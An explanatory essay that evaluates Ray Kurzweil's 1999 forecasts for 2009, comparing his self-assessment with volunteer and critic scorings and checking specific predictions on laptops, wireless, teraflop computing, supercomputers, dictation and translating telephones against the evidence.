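# Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and what actually happened

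## The 1999 forecasts and how they have been scored

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor whose work includes the first scanner able to read print in any typeface, a reading machine for the blind and commercial speech recognition software. He has also written several books on the future of technology. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains a long list of forecasts with dates.

In that book Kurzweil expected computers to reach and then pass human intelligence during the twenty-first century, and he described the world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote Chapter Nine, the description of 2009, in 1998. Well over a hundred of its statements are specific enough to compare with what happened, which is unusual for a book of this sort. Several people have scored the predictions, with widely different results, including 86% from Kurzweil himself and 42% from a group of volunteers.

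### The law of accelerating returns and the 2009 chapter

The forecasts rest on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says that the basic measures of information technology, above all its capacity and what a given sum of money buys, follow predictable exponential paths. Anything that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. Under Moore's law, the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, so it grows by a factor of 32 in a decade. Kurzweil says the amount of data a slice of radio spectrum can carry doubles every thirty months, which gives a factor of 16 over the same period.

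Kurzweil sees Moore's law as describing only the fifth in a line of computing technologies going back to the machines of the 1890 US census. Each improved along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then hardly at all. When progress in one slowed, as it did with vacuum tubes in the 1950s, engineers had a strong reason to develop the next, so computing as a whole kept improving. He claims that growth in computation is "doubly exponential", meaning the doubling time itself gets shorter, because engineers use each generation of machines to design the next.

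Kurzweil concedes that the law cannot be used to predict which company, project or technical standard will win. More importantly, it does not predict what people will do with cheap computing. A price curve shows how much computing a dollar will buy in 2009, but not whether students will dictate to their computers or whether anybody will want to wear one as an earring. Much of the chapter consists of guesses about such uses, so the chapter's forecasts could fail even if the law held perfectly. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, also doubts the curves. Luu complains that Kurzweil looked at their shape and ignored the mechanism behind them, at a time when even undergraduate courses taught that chip makers would soon struggle to keep up the old gains in processor speed.

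Kurzweil wrote the chapter in the present tense, as if reporting from 2009 ("It is now 2009. Individuals primarily use portable computers"). It covers the computer itself, education, disabilities, communication, business and economics, politics and society, the arts, warfare, health and medicine, and philosophy. He attached no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how confident he was in each claim. Many sentences also depend on a word like "commonly", "routinely", "typically" or "most". For example, he wrote that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". Grading that prediction requires first deciding how common such computers would have to be.

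### Kurzweil's tallies and the first critics

People began scoring the predictions before 2009 ended. *Disappointment in the Future* (2009), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, shared a list of them compiled by a member of another forum and commented that it was "not looking good". In January 2010 Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, listed seven predictions for 2009 that he thought were wrong. Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when the book had 108, and that 102 of them were right. His full self-assessment, which is dated October 2010 but cites a Samsung announcement from December, counted 147 predictions instead of 108.

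| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 |
| Essentially correct (expected to come true within a year or a few years) | 13 | 12 |
| Partially correct | 3 | 17 |
| Wrong | 3 (two of them "about 10 years off") | 3 |
| Total | 108 | 147 |

The share of predictions that Kurzweil rated correct or essentially correct fell from 94% to 86% between his two tallies, nine months apart. The second list was longer, with 26 more correct predictions and 14 more partly correct ones. The eight-point drop came entirely from his recount, which is a reason to be careful with any of these percentages.

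In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, argued that Kurzweil's clear successes tend to be unoriginal and that most of his other predictions have so many loopholes that they can hardly fail. Rennie's main example of unoriginality is Kurzweil's forecast, in a 1990 book, of a society that runs on computer networks. The French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel service since 1981, and nearly three million were in use by 1987. This example bears only indirectly on the 2009 chapter. Rennie's more useful observation about the chapter is that Kurzweil keeps joining a true clause to a doubtful one. Computers did get lighter and thinner and did come in many shapes, but the same sentence also predicts computers in rings and earrings. Kurzweil objected to the article, and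 particularly to the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted after Rennie had checked the text. The magazine published its regrets.

Alex Knapp of *Forbes* also reviewed the predictions in 2012, and Kurzweil responded to him too. According to The New Atlantis, a journal whose blog had planned the same exercise, Knapp found most of them wrong. By then a reader could find respectable support for both "nearly all right" and "mostly wrong", though each verdict came from one person.

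### The volunteer assessment

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out to replace the single judge with a panel. He first worked alone, picking ten of the chapter's 63 paragraphs of predictions at random. He found five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one he could not classify. He then broke the text into 172 separate statements and asked for help on LessWrong and on a Reddit forum about the future.

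Nine of the eighteen volunteers submitted assessments, making 531 judgements in total. Each assessed between ten and all 172 of the statements. Every volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have graded the same ones. They rated each statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

Armstrong told volunteers to accept anything that had come true by the end of 2011, two years late, and to assume that Kurzweil meant the United States unless he named another place. They were not to mark a statement down for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" counts as true. They were to give ambiguous statements no benefit of the doubt. If the wording was vague, they were to ask what a reader in 1999 would have pictured and whether that reader could have profited from believing it.

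Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, 42% were true or weakly true, 46% were false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided. The volunteers did not hedge much, as 59% of the judgements were a plain "true" or "false". When Armstrong gave each of the nine volunteers equal weight, so that those who made the most judgements would not dominate, the results hardly changed.

A separate group of volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people earn points for good works, was harsher, with 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. These figures deserve less weight because the volunteers chose which statements to grade and made 204 judgements in all, barely more than one per statement.

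The main panel also gave only about three opinions per statement, and one person supplied almost a third of them. Luu considers the data too sparse and noisy for a meaningful total. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* worried that volunteers may have marked true statements false because they didn't know about devices already on sale, and suggested showing them Kurzweil's evidence and asking again. That would have been a good experiment, but the volunteers would have had to be unaware of a great many devices for this to explain the gap between their 42% and Kurzweil's 86%. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later examined the book as one of five case studies.

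### Why the totals differ

Part of the difference comes from how the predictions were counted. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. Intelligent roads were not in use by then, so the passage taken as a whole is one wrong prediction. Armstrong split it into two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the statement about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, which gave the passage a score of 50% instead of zero.

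Splitting helped Kurzweil there, but it lowers his score elsewhere. If he predicted a technology that never appeared and elaborated on it in three more statements, a grader who keeps the block together records one miss and a grader who splits it records four. It also isn't always clear what counts as a prediction. In one passage of the book, an imaginary visitor from the future tells Kurzweil that new drugs have stopped most forms of cancer from being major killers, and he answers that this is "just not a prediction I was willing to make". Rennie calls this having it both ways.

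Armstrong's list has 172 predictions, 25 more than Kurzweil's. If all 25 were misses, Kurzweil's 127 successes would still be 74% of the total. This is a rough check, because the two men divided the text into predictions differently, but it suggests that the difference in counting accounts for a minor part of the gap between their scores.

Lateness explains even less of the disagreement. Only twelve predictions, 8% of Kurzweil's list, depend on the grade "essentially correct", and Armstrong's volunteers had already allowed two years' grace. The treatment of partly correct predictions doesn't explain it either. The volunteers' 42% includes everything they rated "weakly true", while Kurzweil's 86% excludes his 17 "partially correct" predictions. Including them would raise his score to 98% and widen the disagreement.

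The rest of the difference between the scores comes mostly from how the wording is interpreted. After grading his own ten paragraphs, Armstrong looked at Kurzweil's self-assessment and found that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. The volunteers were told to resolve ambiguities against him. The predictions use words like "commonly" and "most" so often that this difference is enough to change the grades of dozens of statements.

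### Kurzweil's defences

Kurzweil has answered these criticisms, and some of his answers are good. He complains that critics pick out the misses. That is fair against Anissimov, who listed seven errors, because seven errors in 108 predictions would be an excellent record. The complaint doesn't apply to Armstrong, whose volunteers assessed predictions in random order from a list that included the successes.

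Kurzweil also relies on the literal wording of his predictions. Critics had marked as false his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye. He replies that he said only that such displays would exist, not that they would be common, and some did exist. That seems right, since one example is enough to show that something exists. He defends "commonly" in much the same way, but that defense is weak. He had written that three-dimensional chips, with circuits stacked in layers, would be in common use, and he counts this as true because makers of image sensors and a few other parts used them. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey which projected that by 2015 such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market and only about 6% of the rest. Few people would call that common in 2009. One commenter on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil uses "common" to mean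 on sale somewhere. Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil accuses his critics of "myopic" attention to words and then rests his own case on exact wording.

The defence Kurzweil cares about most is that a prediction was late rather than wrong. He had used it earlier in a letter answering the journalist Daniel Lyons, excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil Responds to Newsweek*. There he admits that deaf people did not yet commonly use portable speech-to-text machines, but expects them on the market in the near future. His favourite illustration is a bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. They put up $20,000 over whether, by 2029, a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. In a film Kurzweil made, an artificial character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033, so Kapor wins the money.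 But Kurzweil describes Kapor's real position as being that success is centuries away, if it ever comes, so Kurzweil would have been right on the larger question.

This argument is persuasive as a reply to Kapor. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post that gives its author's impressions from reading many old forecasts, lends it some general support. It reports that educated opinion has usually underestimated what would become feasible, and that futurists have judged feasibility better but have often expected things too soon. But the argument works poorly for the 2009 chapter. Few people in 1998 thought that computers would never get lighter or that phones would never go online, so the hard part of those predictions was the date. Kurzweil himself says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and a rating of "essentially correct" for translation by telephone would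 not have helped an entrepreneur who had built a business around his date for it.

Kurzweil adds that he specified his predictions by decade, not by year. The book's progression from 2009 to 2019 to 2029 gives this reading some support. But if a forecast for 2009 may come true at any time before 2019, it is unclear why the book has a separate chapter on 2019.

### Later reviews and the missing baseline

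Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019. This time, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements, and Kurzweil did much worse. About half the judgements were "false", and only 24% were "true" or "weakly true". On five statements, every volunteer who gave a grade chose "false". Most of these concerned virtual reality and simulated touch.

Luu rejects totals of this kind because volunteers skipped statements as they pleased, so the sum of all their votes does not give the share of predictions that came true. *Dan Luu on Futurist Predictions* (2022), a reply on LessWrong, reworked the 2019 data statement by statement. Three of the 105 statements count as true if the average grade must be close to "true", six if the median grade must be "true", and fourteen if "true" need only be the most frequent grade. These counts range from 3% to 13% of the statements.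 Luu calls the figure of 12% of votes for "true" nonsensical, but it falls within that range. Luu's own score for Kurzweil is 7%, which is not comparable with the 42% because it comes from a strict reading of a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions rather than from the 2009 chapter.

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems Fine*, looked at the same two volunteer studies and rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". Luu thinks this is far too kind. They can disagree so widely because none of the studies established how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can score 90% by making safe, uninformative predictions, while 42% would be remarkable if the predictions were truly surprising.

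Armstrong wrote that even 30% is much better than chance. When a reader asked how he had calculated chance, he said that it was a subjective impression and that there was no decent way to set a base rate for such varied claims. Another commenter pointed out that many of the predictions are not independent. If computing keeps getting cheaper, many of them come true together, and the forecaster gets a dozen points for one insight.

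Karnofsky's article describes a partly better way to score predictions. The research group Arb scored old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and rated each for difficulty, from generally known at the time to prescient with no trend to go on. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein closer to 35%, at ranges of thirty years or more. Kurzweil's 42% over ten years does not look extraordinary beside those results, but the comparison is loose because his statements have no difficulty ratings.

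Hindsight would bias any ratings made now, so a record of what other people expected in 1999 would be more useful. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one commenter remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school, when it was new, and noting in the margins which predictions seemed believable. The commenter offered to look for the copy.

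## Portable, wireless and embedded computers, and computing power

Kurzweil's first forecast in the 2009 chapter was that individuals would "primarily use portable computers". He grades it correct, and the sales figures support him. ABC News' *Notebook PCs Outsell Desktops, First Time Ever* (2008) cites the market research firm iSuppli, which found that worldwide notebook sales rose 40% from a year earlier to 38.6 million in the third quarter of 2008, while desktop sales slipped to 38.5 million. Netbooks, a new kind of small, cheap laptop, probably account for that narrow lead. Khaleej Times' *Notebooks outship desktops for first time* (2008) adds that Acer alone shipped almost three million more notebooks than in the previous quarter, mostly netbooks.

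Ownership changed more slowly than sales because people keep old desktops for years. Pew Research Center's *Mobile Access 2010* (2010) found that 55% of American adults owned a laptop in May 2010, eight points more than a year earlier, while 62% owned a desktop, about the same as before. In 2009, then, roughly 47% had a laptop, well below the share with a desktop. At that pace, laptops would catch up in 2011, just within the two extra years that Armstrong allowed. The forecast was slightly early for laptops, but clearly true if mobile phones count as computers.

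Kurzweil was also right that portable computers would become dramatically lighter and thinner, though his comparison slightly exaggerates the change. He compares a typical laptop of the late 1990s, the 7.1-pound ThinkPad 380, with an ultrathin ThinkPad weighing 2.43 pounds.

### Wireless access and media without objects

Kurzweil predicted that computers in 2009 would "routinely include wireless technology" and connect to an ever-present network that was reliable, instantly available and very fast. He later graded this prediction correct because virtually every laptop made in 2009 had Wi-Fi and every smartphone had a mobile data connection.

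Kurzweil was right that wireless hardware would be routine by 2009, but he was too optimistic about the network. People also used the equipment less than its presence might suggest. In the April 2009 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Wireless Internet Use* (2009), 56% of American adults had gone online wirelessly at some point, 39% with a laptop and 32% with a phone or other handheld device. The 56% includes anyone who had connected even once. Another 24% used the internet but had never done so wirelessly, and the remaining 20% were not online at all. Kurzweil's evidence for the ever-present network is a long list of places with hotspots, including coffee shops, airports and fuel stations, so people often still had to go somewhere to find a connection.

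He also wrote that "cables are disappearing", with short-distance wireless links to pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard". He calls this correct and points out that he never said cables would be gone. Armstrong, grading alone in *Kurzweil's Predictions*, looked round his cable-filled office and rated the prediction "weakly true". One commenter there accepted only the microphones among the five devices, and another disputed even those, because most headsets for desktop computers had wires. Nearly all displays had cables. "Weakly true" seems generous, since most of the listed items failed.

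Kurzweil gave different grades to two nearly identical predictions about digital media. He marked as correct his computing forecast that books, albums, films and software would be distributed as data files and typically have no associated physical object. He marked his business forecast, that "most purchases" of such things would involve no physical object, as only "essentially correct", conceding that it "was not quite realized in 2009".

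Kurzweil's concession is the better reading, and the prediction's accuracy depends on the medium. For music he has a good case. Apple's iTunes Store became the largest music seller in the United States in April 2008, ahead of Walmart and Best Buy, and sold its ten billionth song in February 2010. He also cites its 70% share of online music sales, but that figure excludes discs. For films he admits that online distribution only began in earnest in 2010.

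Kurzweil reports that Amazon's e-book sales passed its print book sales in December 2009, but Amazon also made the Kindle, and its customers were hardly typical readers. Pew Research Center's *E-reader ownership doubles in six months* (2011) found that 6% of American adults owned an e-reader in November 2010 and 12% did in May 2011, the first double-digit figure since Pew began asking in April 2009. People could read e-books on other devices, but these numbers make it very unlikely that a typical book was a digital file in 2009. They are also evidence against a separate forecast, that people would routinely read books, magazines and newspapers on displays the size of small books. Kurzweil grades that forecast correct and cites three million Kindles sold by January 2010, which is about one for every hundred Americans even if all of them were sold to Americans.

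Kurzweil also predicted that most people would prefer to keep private information under their own physical control, even though central storage services would exist. He grades this correct and quotes a 2008 Pew report in which 90% of the people using such online services would be very concerned if the company sold their data. But in the same report, 69% of online Americans were using webmail, storing data online or running software over the web. If the forecast is about what people said they preferred, it was true, but a reader in 1999 who concluded from it that online storage would fail would have been wrong.

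### What counts as a computer

Whether several of the stranger forecasts came true depends on what counts as a computer. Kurzweil counts any device with a processor that serves an individual, even if it is not sold as a computer. This is reasonable for phones, because the chapter describes personal computers that make phone calls, access the web and give directions, which is a fair description of a smartphone.

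Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies", linked by a "body LAN", a small network worn on the body. He grades this as essentially correct, but that requires a very loose count. His example is someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod or a headset in their pockets, and a computer and a printer in front of them. He counts several computers inside some of these devices and expects multi-core chips, which have two, four or eight processing units, to bring the total above twelve "very soon". By that method, three phones with four-core chips would count as a dozen computers. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a multi-core processor isn't more than one computer, and wasn't in 1990 either.

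In 2010, Pew Research Center asked Americans which of seven devices they owned: mobile phones, desktops, laptops, music players, game consoles, e-readers and tablets. The median adult owned only three, and people don't carry desktops or consoles around. Rennie, in IEEE Spectrum, was willing to count even credit cards with chips as computers, but still doubted that many people carried a dozen or had anything networked beyond a phone and its wireless earpiece. The forecast was false, and a few more years of multi-core chips would not have made it true in any sense a reader in 1999 would have recognised.

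Kurzweil does better with "most portable computers do not have keyboards", which he grades correct, counting phones, tablets, cameras, music players and game players. He defends the forecast by citing his description of devices that make calls and access the web, so cameras and most music players, which did neither, should not count. Phones alone are enough to support the prediction. In 2010, 85% of American adults had one, and most phones had a number pad or a touch screen instead of an alphabetic keyboard. At least one of Armstrong's volunteers reported that the claim had been marked true. Another reader objected that notebooks had keyboards and that phones were no replacement for them.

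Kurzweil also grades as correct his forecast that personal computers would have "no moving parts" and purely electronic memory, but this again depends on which devices count as personal computers. The forecast was true of phones and most music players, but not of ordinary laptops, which had spinning hard disks and often a disc drive as well. His examples of laptops with solid-state storage were recent novelties, such as a Toshiba from 2009 and an Apple from 2010.

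Kurzweil uses laptop sales to show that people mainly used portable computers, but phones and music players to show that portable computers had no keyboards or moving parts. If he had counted phones and music players as computers throughout, he could have been right all three times, but the forecasts would have been much less impressive. Most mobile phones already had no alphabetic keyboard in 1998, and pocket organisers operated with a stylus were already on sale. Rennie made this objection to a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If a smartphone counts as a computer that has disappeared, then computers had already disappeared by the time of the talk, when some of the audience probably carried smartphones.

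The forecast that computers would be "commonly embedded" in clothing and jewellery such as rings and earrings was false as written, even under a generous definition of a personal computer. Kurzweil grades it correct. He mentions iPods clipped to sleeves, a running shoe with a microprocessor in the sole, health monitors woven into undergarments and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. But a pocket with a phone in it is not an embedded computer, and he names no computer in a ring or an earring. He also cites a VDC Research estimate that about 500 million processors went into wearable products in 2009, but a processor in a hearing aid is not a personal computer. The forecast was most accurate about watches, since LG and Eurotech did make computers for the wrist, though few people wore them.

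Kurzweil predicted that the average household would have more than a hundred computers, most of them embedded in appliances and built-in communication systems. He grades this essentially correct. Washing machines, televisions, remote controls, toys and printers all contained small processors with their own memory and software, and he was right that nearly all the computers in a house would be embedded. But VDC Research put the average at about 30 per home, so his number was too high by a factor of about three. Kurzweil describes the VDC figure as "several dozen", adds three dozen for a car and says the total approximates a hundred, but 30 plus 36 is 66. A second such car would bring the total to 102, but a car is neither an appliance nor a built-in communication system.

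### Glasses, cameras and stacked chips

Kurzweil graded his prediction about display glasses as correct, which is fair because the US Army's Stryker Brigade had used displays that project images onto the retina for several years. Consumers hardly used such displays.

Kurzweil grades his whole forecast about cameras as correct, but only half of it was. The chapter predicted that computers would routinely include video cameras and "reliably identify their owners from their faces". Most notebooks did have cameras by 2009, and some Toshiba laptops let their owners log in by face, but Kurzweil himself writes that face recognition systems were available "even if not widely used yet".

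Rennie's market figures and Kurzweil's own timetable both count against Kurzweil's forecast that three-dimensional chips would be common in 2009. He expected the most promising method of stacking circuits, which runs connections vertically through holes in the silicon, to reach memory chips in 2012 and microprocessors in 2014. A transition had perhaps begun by 2009, but the forecast was false for chips in general.

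### A trillion operations for $1,000

Kurzweil predicted that a $1,000 personal computer in 2009 would perform about a trillion calculations per second, or one teraflop. He grades this correct and lists the parts needed: a motherboard for $100 or less, other parts for $300 and a graphics card for up to $600. Nvidia's GTX 280 card had a peak speed of 0.9 teraflops and cost about $500. ATI's 4870 X2 had a peak speed of 2 teraflops and cost about the same.

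A graphics card has hundreds of small arithmetic units that carry out the same instruction on different numbers, for example on different dots of an image. Its peak speed is the number of units multiplied by the operations each can do per clock tick and by the number of ticks per second. This figure assumes that every unit is always busy. Many ordinary programs can't keep the units busy, because each step depends on the result of the one before or because the units must wait for data from memory.

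TOP500's *November 2009* (2009), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists each machine's peak speed and its speed on Linpack, a test of solving a very large set of linear equations. China's Tianhe-1 used the same family of ATI cards that Kurzweil recommends.

| Machine | Peak (petaflops) | Reached on Linpack (petaflops) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | 2.33 | 1.76 | 75% |
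| Roadrunner | 1.38 | 1.04 | 76% |
| Tianhe-1 | 1.21 | 0.56 | 47% |

Tianhe-1 lost more than half its peak speed on Linpack, even though Linpack suits parallel hardware well. Kurzweil wrongly names Jaguar as a supercomputer built from graphics boards of this sort. DOE Pulse's *Jaguar ranked world's fastest supercomputer* (2009) describes an upgrade from four-core to six-core processors, and the TOP500 entry lists ordinary AMD Opterons.

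A program that has to run one step at a time depends on the main processor, which by Kurzweil's own figure performs a little over two billion operations per second, roughly a five-hundredth of a teraflop. He correctly predicted that most computing would still be sequential in 2009. So $1,000 did buy a trillion operations per second, but most of what people did with their computers could not use them.

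The engineering problem that Luu accuses Kurzweil of ignoring helps explain why the speed appeared on the graphics card. For decades, smaller transistors also needed less voltage, so each new chip could run faster without getting hotter, a pattern engineers call Dennard scaling. When this pattern broke down, manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip but could no longer raise its clock speed in the old way, so they added more processing units. The change had little effect on the growth in total operations per dollar, but it noticeably slowed the gains in speed for ordinary programs. Kurzweil forecast the total, and his forecast was correct as a statement about the hardware's peak performance.

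### Twenty petaflops and the brain

Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would reach 20 petaflops, his own estimate of the hardware capacity of the human brain. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Every factor is rough, and treating a connection between neurons as a device that does one simple calculation at a time is a large assumption. A computer that reached this speed would run its existing programs faster, but the speed alone would not enable it to do what a brain does.

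Jaguar, the fastest machine on the November 2009 list, reached 1.76 petaflops. The forecast was too high by a factor of 11.4, or 8.6 against Jaguar's peak speed. CRN's *Supercomputer Face-Off* quotes IBM as saying that supercomputer power had grown about a thousandfold in ten years, very nearly doubling every year. At that rate, an 11.4-fold increase would take about three and a half years (10 × log(11.4)/log(1,000)).

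Kurzweil grades his forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer by 2009 as essentially correct, pointing to Sequoia, an IBM machine due in 2012. Sequoia topped the TOP500 list in June 2012, but 20 petaflops was its peak speed, and it reached only 16.3 on the Linpack benchmark. The first machine to pass 20 petaflops on Linpack was China's Tianhe-2, which reached 33.9 in June 2013.

One critic called the forecast "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil said it was off by a few years. Both were describing the same error, because when speeds double every year, a forecast that is three and a half years early is also too high by more than a factor of ten. The forecast was wrong for 2009, and "a few years" is a fair description of the delay.

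If IBM's rate is right, the fastest computer in 1998, when Kurzweil wrote the chapter, ran at roughly 1.1 teraflops. Speeds would have had to grow about 2.4-fold every year to reach 20 petaflops by 2009, but they only doubled each year. Extending the existing trend would have given a much better forecast. Kurzweil believed that the doubling time itself would shrink, but it did not shrink nearly enough for these machines over those eleven years.

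In a related forecast, Kurzweil predicted that people would harvest unused computing power on the internet to create "virtual parallel supercomputers with human brain hardware capacity". Folding@home, a Stanford project that simulates how proteins fold, did use volunteers' computers this way and ran at 3.874 petaflops. Kurzweil describes this as almost a quarter of the brain's speed, but it is 19% of his own standard of 20 petaflops. He still grades the forecast correct, which is less strict than his treatment of his supercomputer forecast, which he graded only "essentially correct" for falling short of the same number.

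His other figures don't make up the shortfall. He credits another group of volunteer projects with 1,382 petaflops, which would equal about seventy brains, but he also ranks it behind Folding@home, so he must mean 1.382. He then cites an analyst's guess that Google had "perhaps 20 to 100 petaflops" by 2008. Even if the guess was right, that capacity was in Google's own servers, which were doing Google's work, and was not harvested from the internet.

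## Speech recognition, computer assistants and translation

Kurzweil's own companies had made reading machines and speech recognition software. Much of his evidence for 2009 comes from Nuance Communications, which sold the Dragon dictation programs. Nuance grew partly out of his first major company and used technology from another of his companies, so he had unusual expertise in the subject and some reason for optimism.

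These were still among his worst forecasts, even by his own grading. He repeated several of them in different parts of the chapter, and the grades for the same prediction don't always match.

| Forecast for 2009 | Part of the chapter | Kurzweil's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most text is dictated, far more accurately than human transcribers could manage | Computers | Partially correct |
| Most text is created by speaking | Education | Wrong |
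| Writers use voice-activated word processing | The arts | Correct |
| Spoken interfaces are ubiquitous | Computers | Partially correct |
| Intelligent assistants are a primary way to use information services | Business | Partially correct |
| Students use computers mainly by voice and a pencil-like pointer | Education | Partially correct |
| Synthetic voices sound fully human | Education | Partially correct |
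| Translating telephones are commonly used for many language pairs | Communication | Essentially correct |
| Machines translate speech in real time and hearing people commonly use them | Disabilities | Correct |
| Deaf people commonly use portable speech-to-text machines | Disabilities | Partially correct |

Kurzweil graded only three of these ten predictions correct or essentially correct, compared with 86% of his whole list. The other seven make up more than a third of the twenty predictions he graded partially correct or wrong.

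### Dictation

The first two forecasts in the table are nearly the same, and "wrong" is the better grade for both. Kurzweil admits under each that most text was not dictated. The first could earn partial credit only for its claim about accuracy, but under that forecast he mostly discusses new phone apps and doesn't make any comparison with human transcribers.

The dictation programs of 2009 relied on statistics. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014), co-written by Raj Reddy, who led early speech recognition research at Carnegie Mellon University, explains the method. Every 10 milliseconds, the recogniser takes a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long and measures its strength at different frequencies. It then searches for the sequence of words W with the highest value of P(W) × P(X|W), which is the probability of the words multiplied by the probability of the measurements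 X if somebody says those words.

Before 2010, engineers usually estimated the second factor with a hidden Markov model, which treats a word as a chain of short sound states. A mixture of bell curves described how each state tends to sound. Engineers estimated the first factor by counting how often words follow one another in large collections of text. These counts cover only a few words at a time, so they carry little information about what a whole sentence means.

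This worked well for one person speaking clearly into a good microphone. Kurzweil reports that Dragon NaturallySpeaking got 99.5% of his words right after ten minutes of training on his voice, and *The New York Times* had given the same figure for an earlier version. But sellers were already claiming up to 99% accuracy in 1999, so the product he predicted nearly existed at the time.

Human transcribers were still more accurate than speech recognition software. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* (2014) reports that the best average accuracy in the studies it covers was 99.6% for human transcription and 98.5% for speech recognition. The software's error rate was nearly four times as high, though the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different studies.

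*The accuracy of radiology speech recognition reports* (du Toit, Hattingh and Pitcher, 2015) compared the first 300 reports that radiologists at a Cape Town hospital produced with speech recognition in March 2010 with the first 300 that transcribers typed from recordings. Errors appeared in 25.6% of the speech-recognised reports and 9.3% of the typed ones. Errors that could confuse a doctor or affect treatment appeared in 9.6% of the speech-recognised reports and 2.3% of the typed ones. In one case "no bony metastases" became "no boy metastases", a mistake that a transcriber who understood the sentence would be unlikely to make.

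The hospital had introduced the software only weeks before, and many of its radiologists spoke English as a second language. Yet four years later, when the hospital had the same software and no longer routinely used transcribers, du Toit and colleagues found errors in 24.3% of the reports. Two North American studies had found 22% and 23%. Kurzweil was right that software would displace transcribers, but at this hospital it made more mistakes than they did.

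Conversation was much harder to recognise than dictation, because people hesitate, correct themselves and speak informally. Researchers test conversational speech recognition with Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports an error rate of 23.6% for a traditional recogniser of the kind described above.

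Experts had long cited a human error rate of about 4%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) traced that figure to a "personal communication" with no clear origin. They slipped the test recordings into the normal workload of professional transcribers and measured an error rate of 5.9%. The traditional recogniser therefore made about four times as many errors as the professionals, whereas Kurzweil had expected machines to be far more accurate.

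### Phone menus and assistants

Kurzweil predicted that "language user interfaces", which let people operate a computer by talking, would be everywhere. They would handle simple purchases and enquiries, often with an animated face, so that making a reservation would feel like a video call with a simulated person. He expected designers of these simulated personalities to be in demand, and predicted that the public's two favourites would be Maggie, supposedly a waitress at a café in Harvard Square, and Michelle, a New Orleans stripper.

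The closest thing to Kurzweil's predicted assistants in wide use in 2009 was the automated telephone line. A flight-booking system, for example, needs only a few details, such as the flight and departure date, and can ignore almost everything else a caller might say. Coding Horror's *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* notes that saying "one" into a phone worked about as well as pressing the button, but that accuracy fell when callers could use a wider vocabulary. Kurzweil correctly predicted that spoken interfaces would be narrowly focused on particular tasks. But these phone lines lacked the faces he predicted, and companies were already developing them when he wrote.

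Kurzweil's other examples arrived at the end of 2009 or later. Dragon Dictation, a free iPhone app released in December 2009, turned speech into text but did not answer questions. Siri, which Apple later bought, could answer questions and make dinner reservations. It was the closest match to his forecast, but it launched in February 2010 and had no animated face. For a talking face, he cites Ramona, the character from his film, who also appeared on his website.

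Kurzweil concedes that no single assistant yet combined all the elements, and that such interfaces were not ubiquitous and "probably won't be over the next few years". He also reports that smartphones made up only 30% of American mobile phones in December 2010, so smartphone assistants could not have been a primary interface for most people. A rating of "partially correct" is generous, because the prediction was about how widely people would use these interfaces and the evidence shows only that the parts existed.

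### Translating telephones

The chapter describes a phone call in which "you speak in English and your Japanese friend hears you in Japanese". Kurzweil expected such calls to be common for many language pairs and a routine feature of personal computers.

In his self-assessment, Kurzweil admits that no translating telephone was on sale "as of June 2009". Sakhr Software launched a spoken Arabic translator that month, and Jibbigo, an iPhone app that translated speech between Spanish and English, followed in October. He grades his forecast of translating telephones "essentially correct" under communication but "correct" under disabilities, where he credits Jibbigo with five languages. Jibbigo supported only Spanish and English in 2009 and added Japanese, Chinese and Iraqi Arabic in 2010.

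Jibbigo also translated for two people sharing a phone, not for two people on a call. Kurzweil's other examples were further from ordinary use. IBM had supplied English–Arabic software for American military laptops in 2006, and Kurzweil had been demonstrating his own prototype since 2008. The forecast was false for 2009 on both common use and the number of languages, even if "common" does not mean ubiquitous, as he argued.

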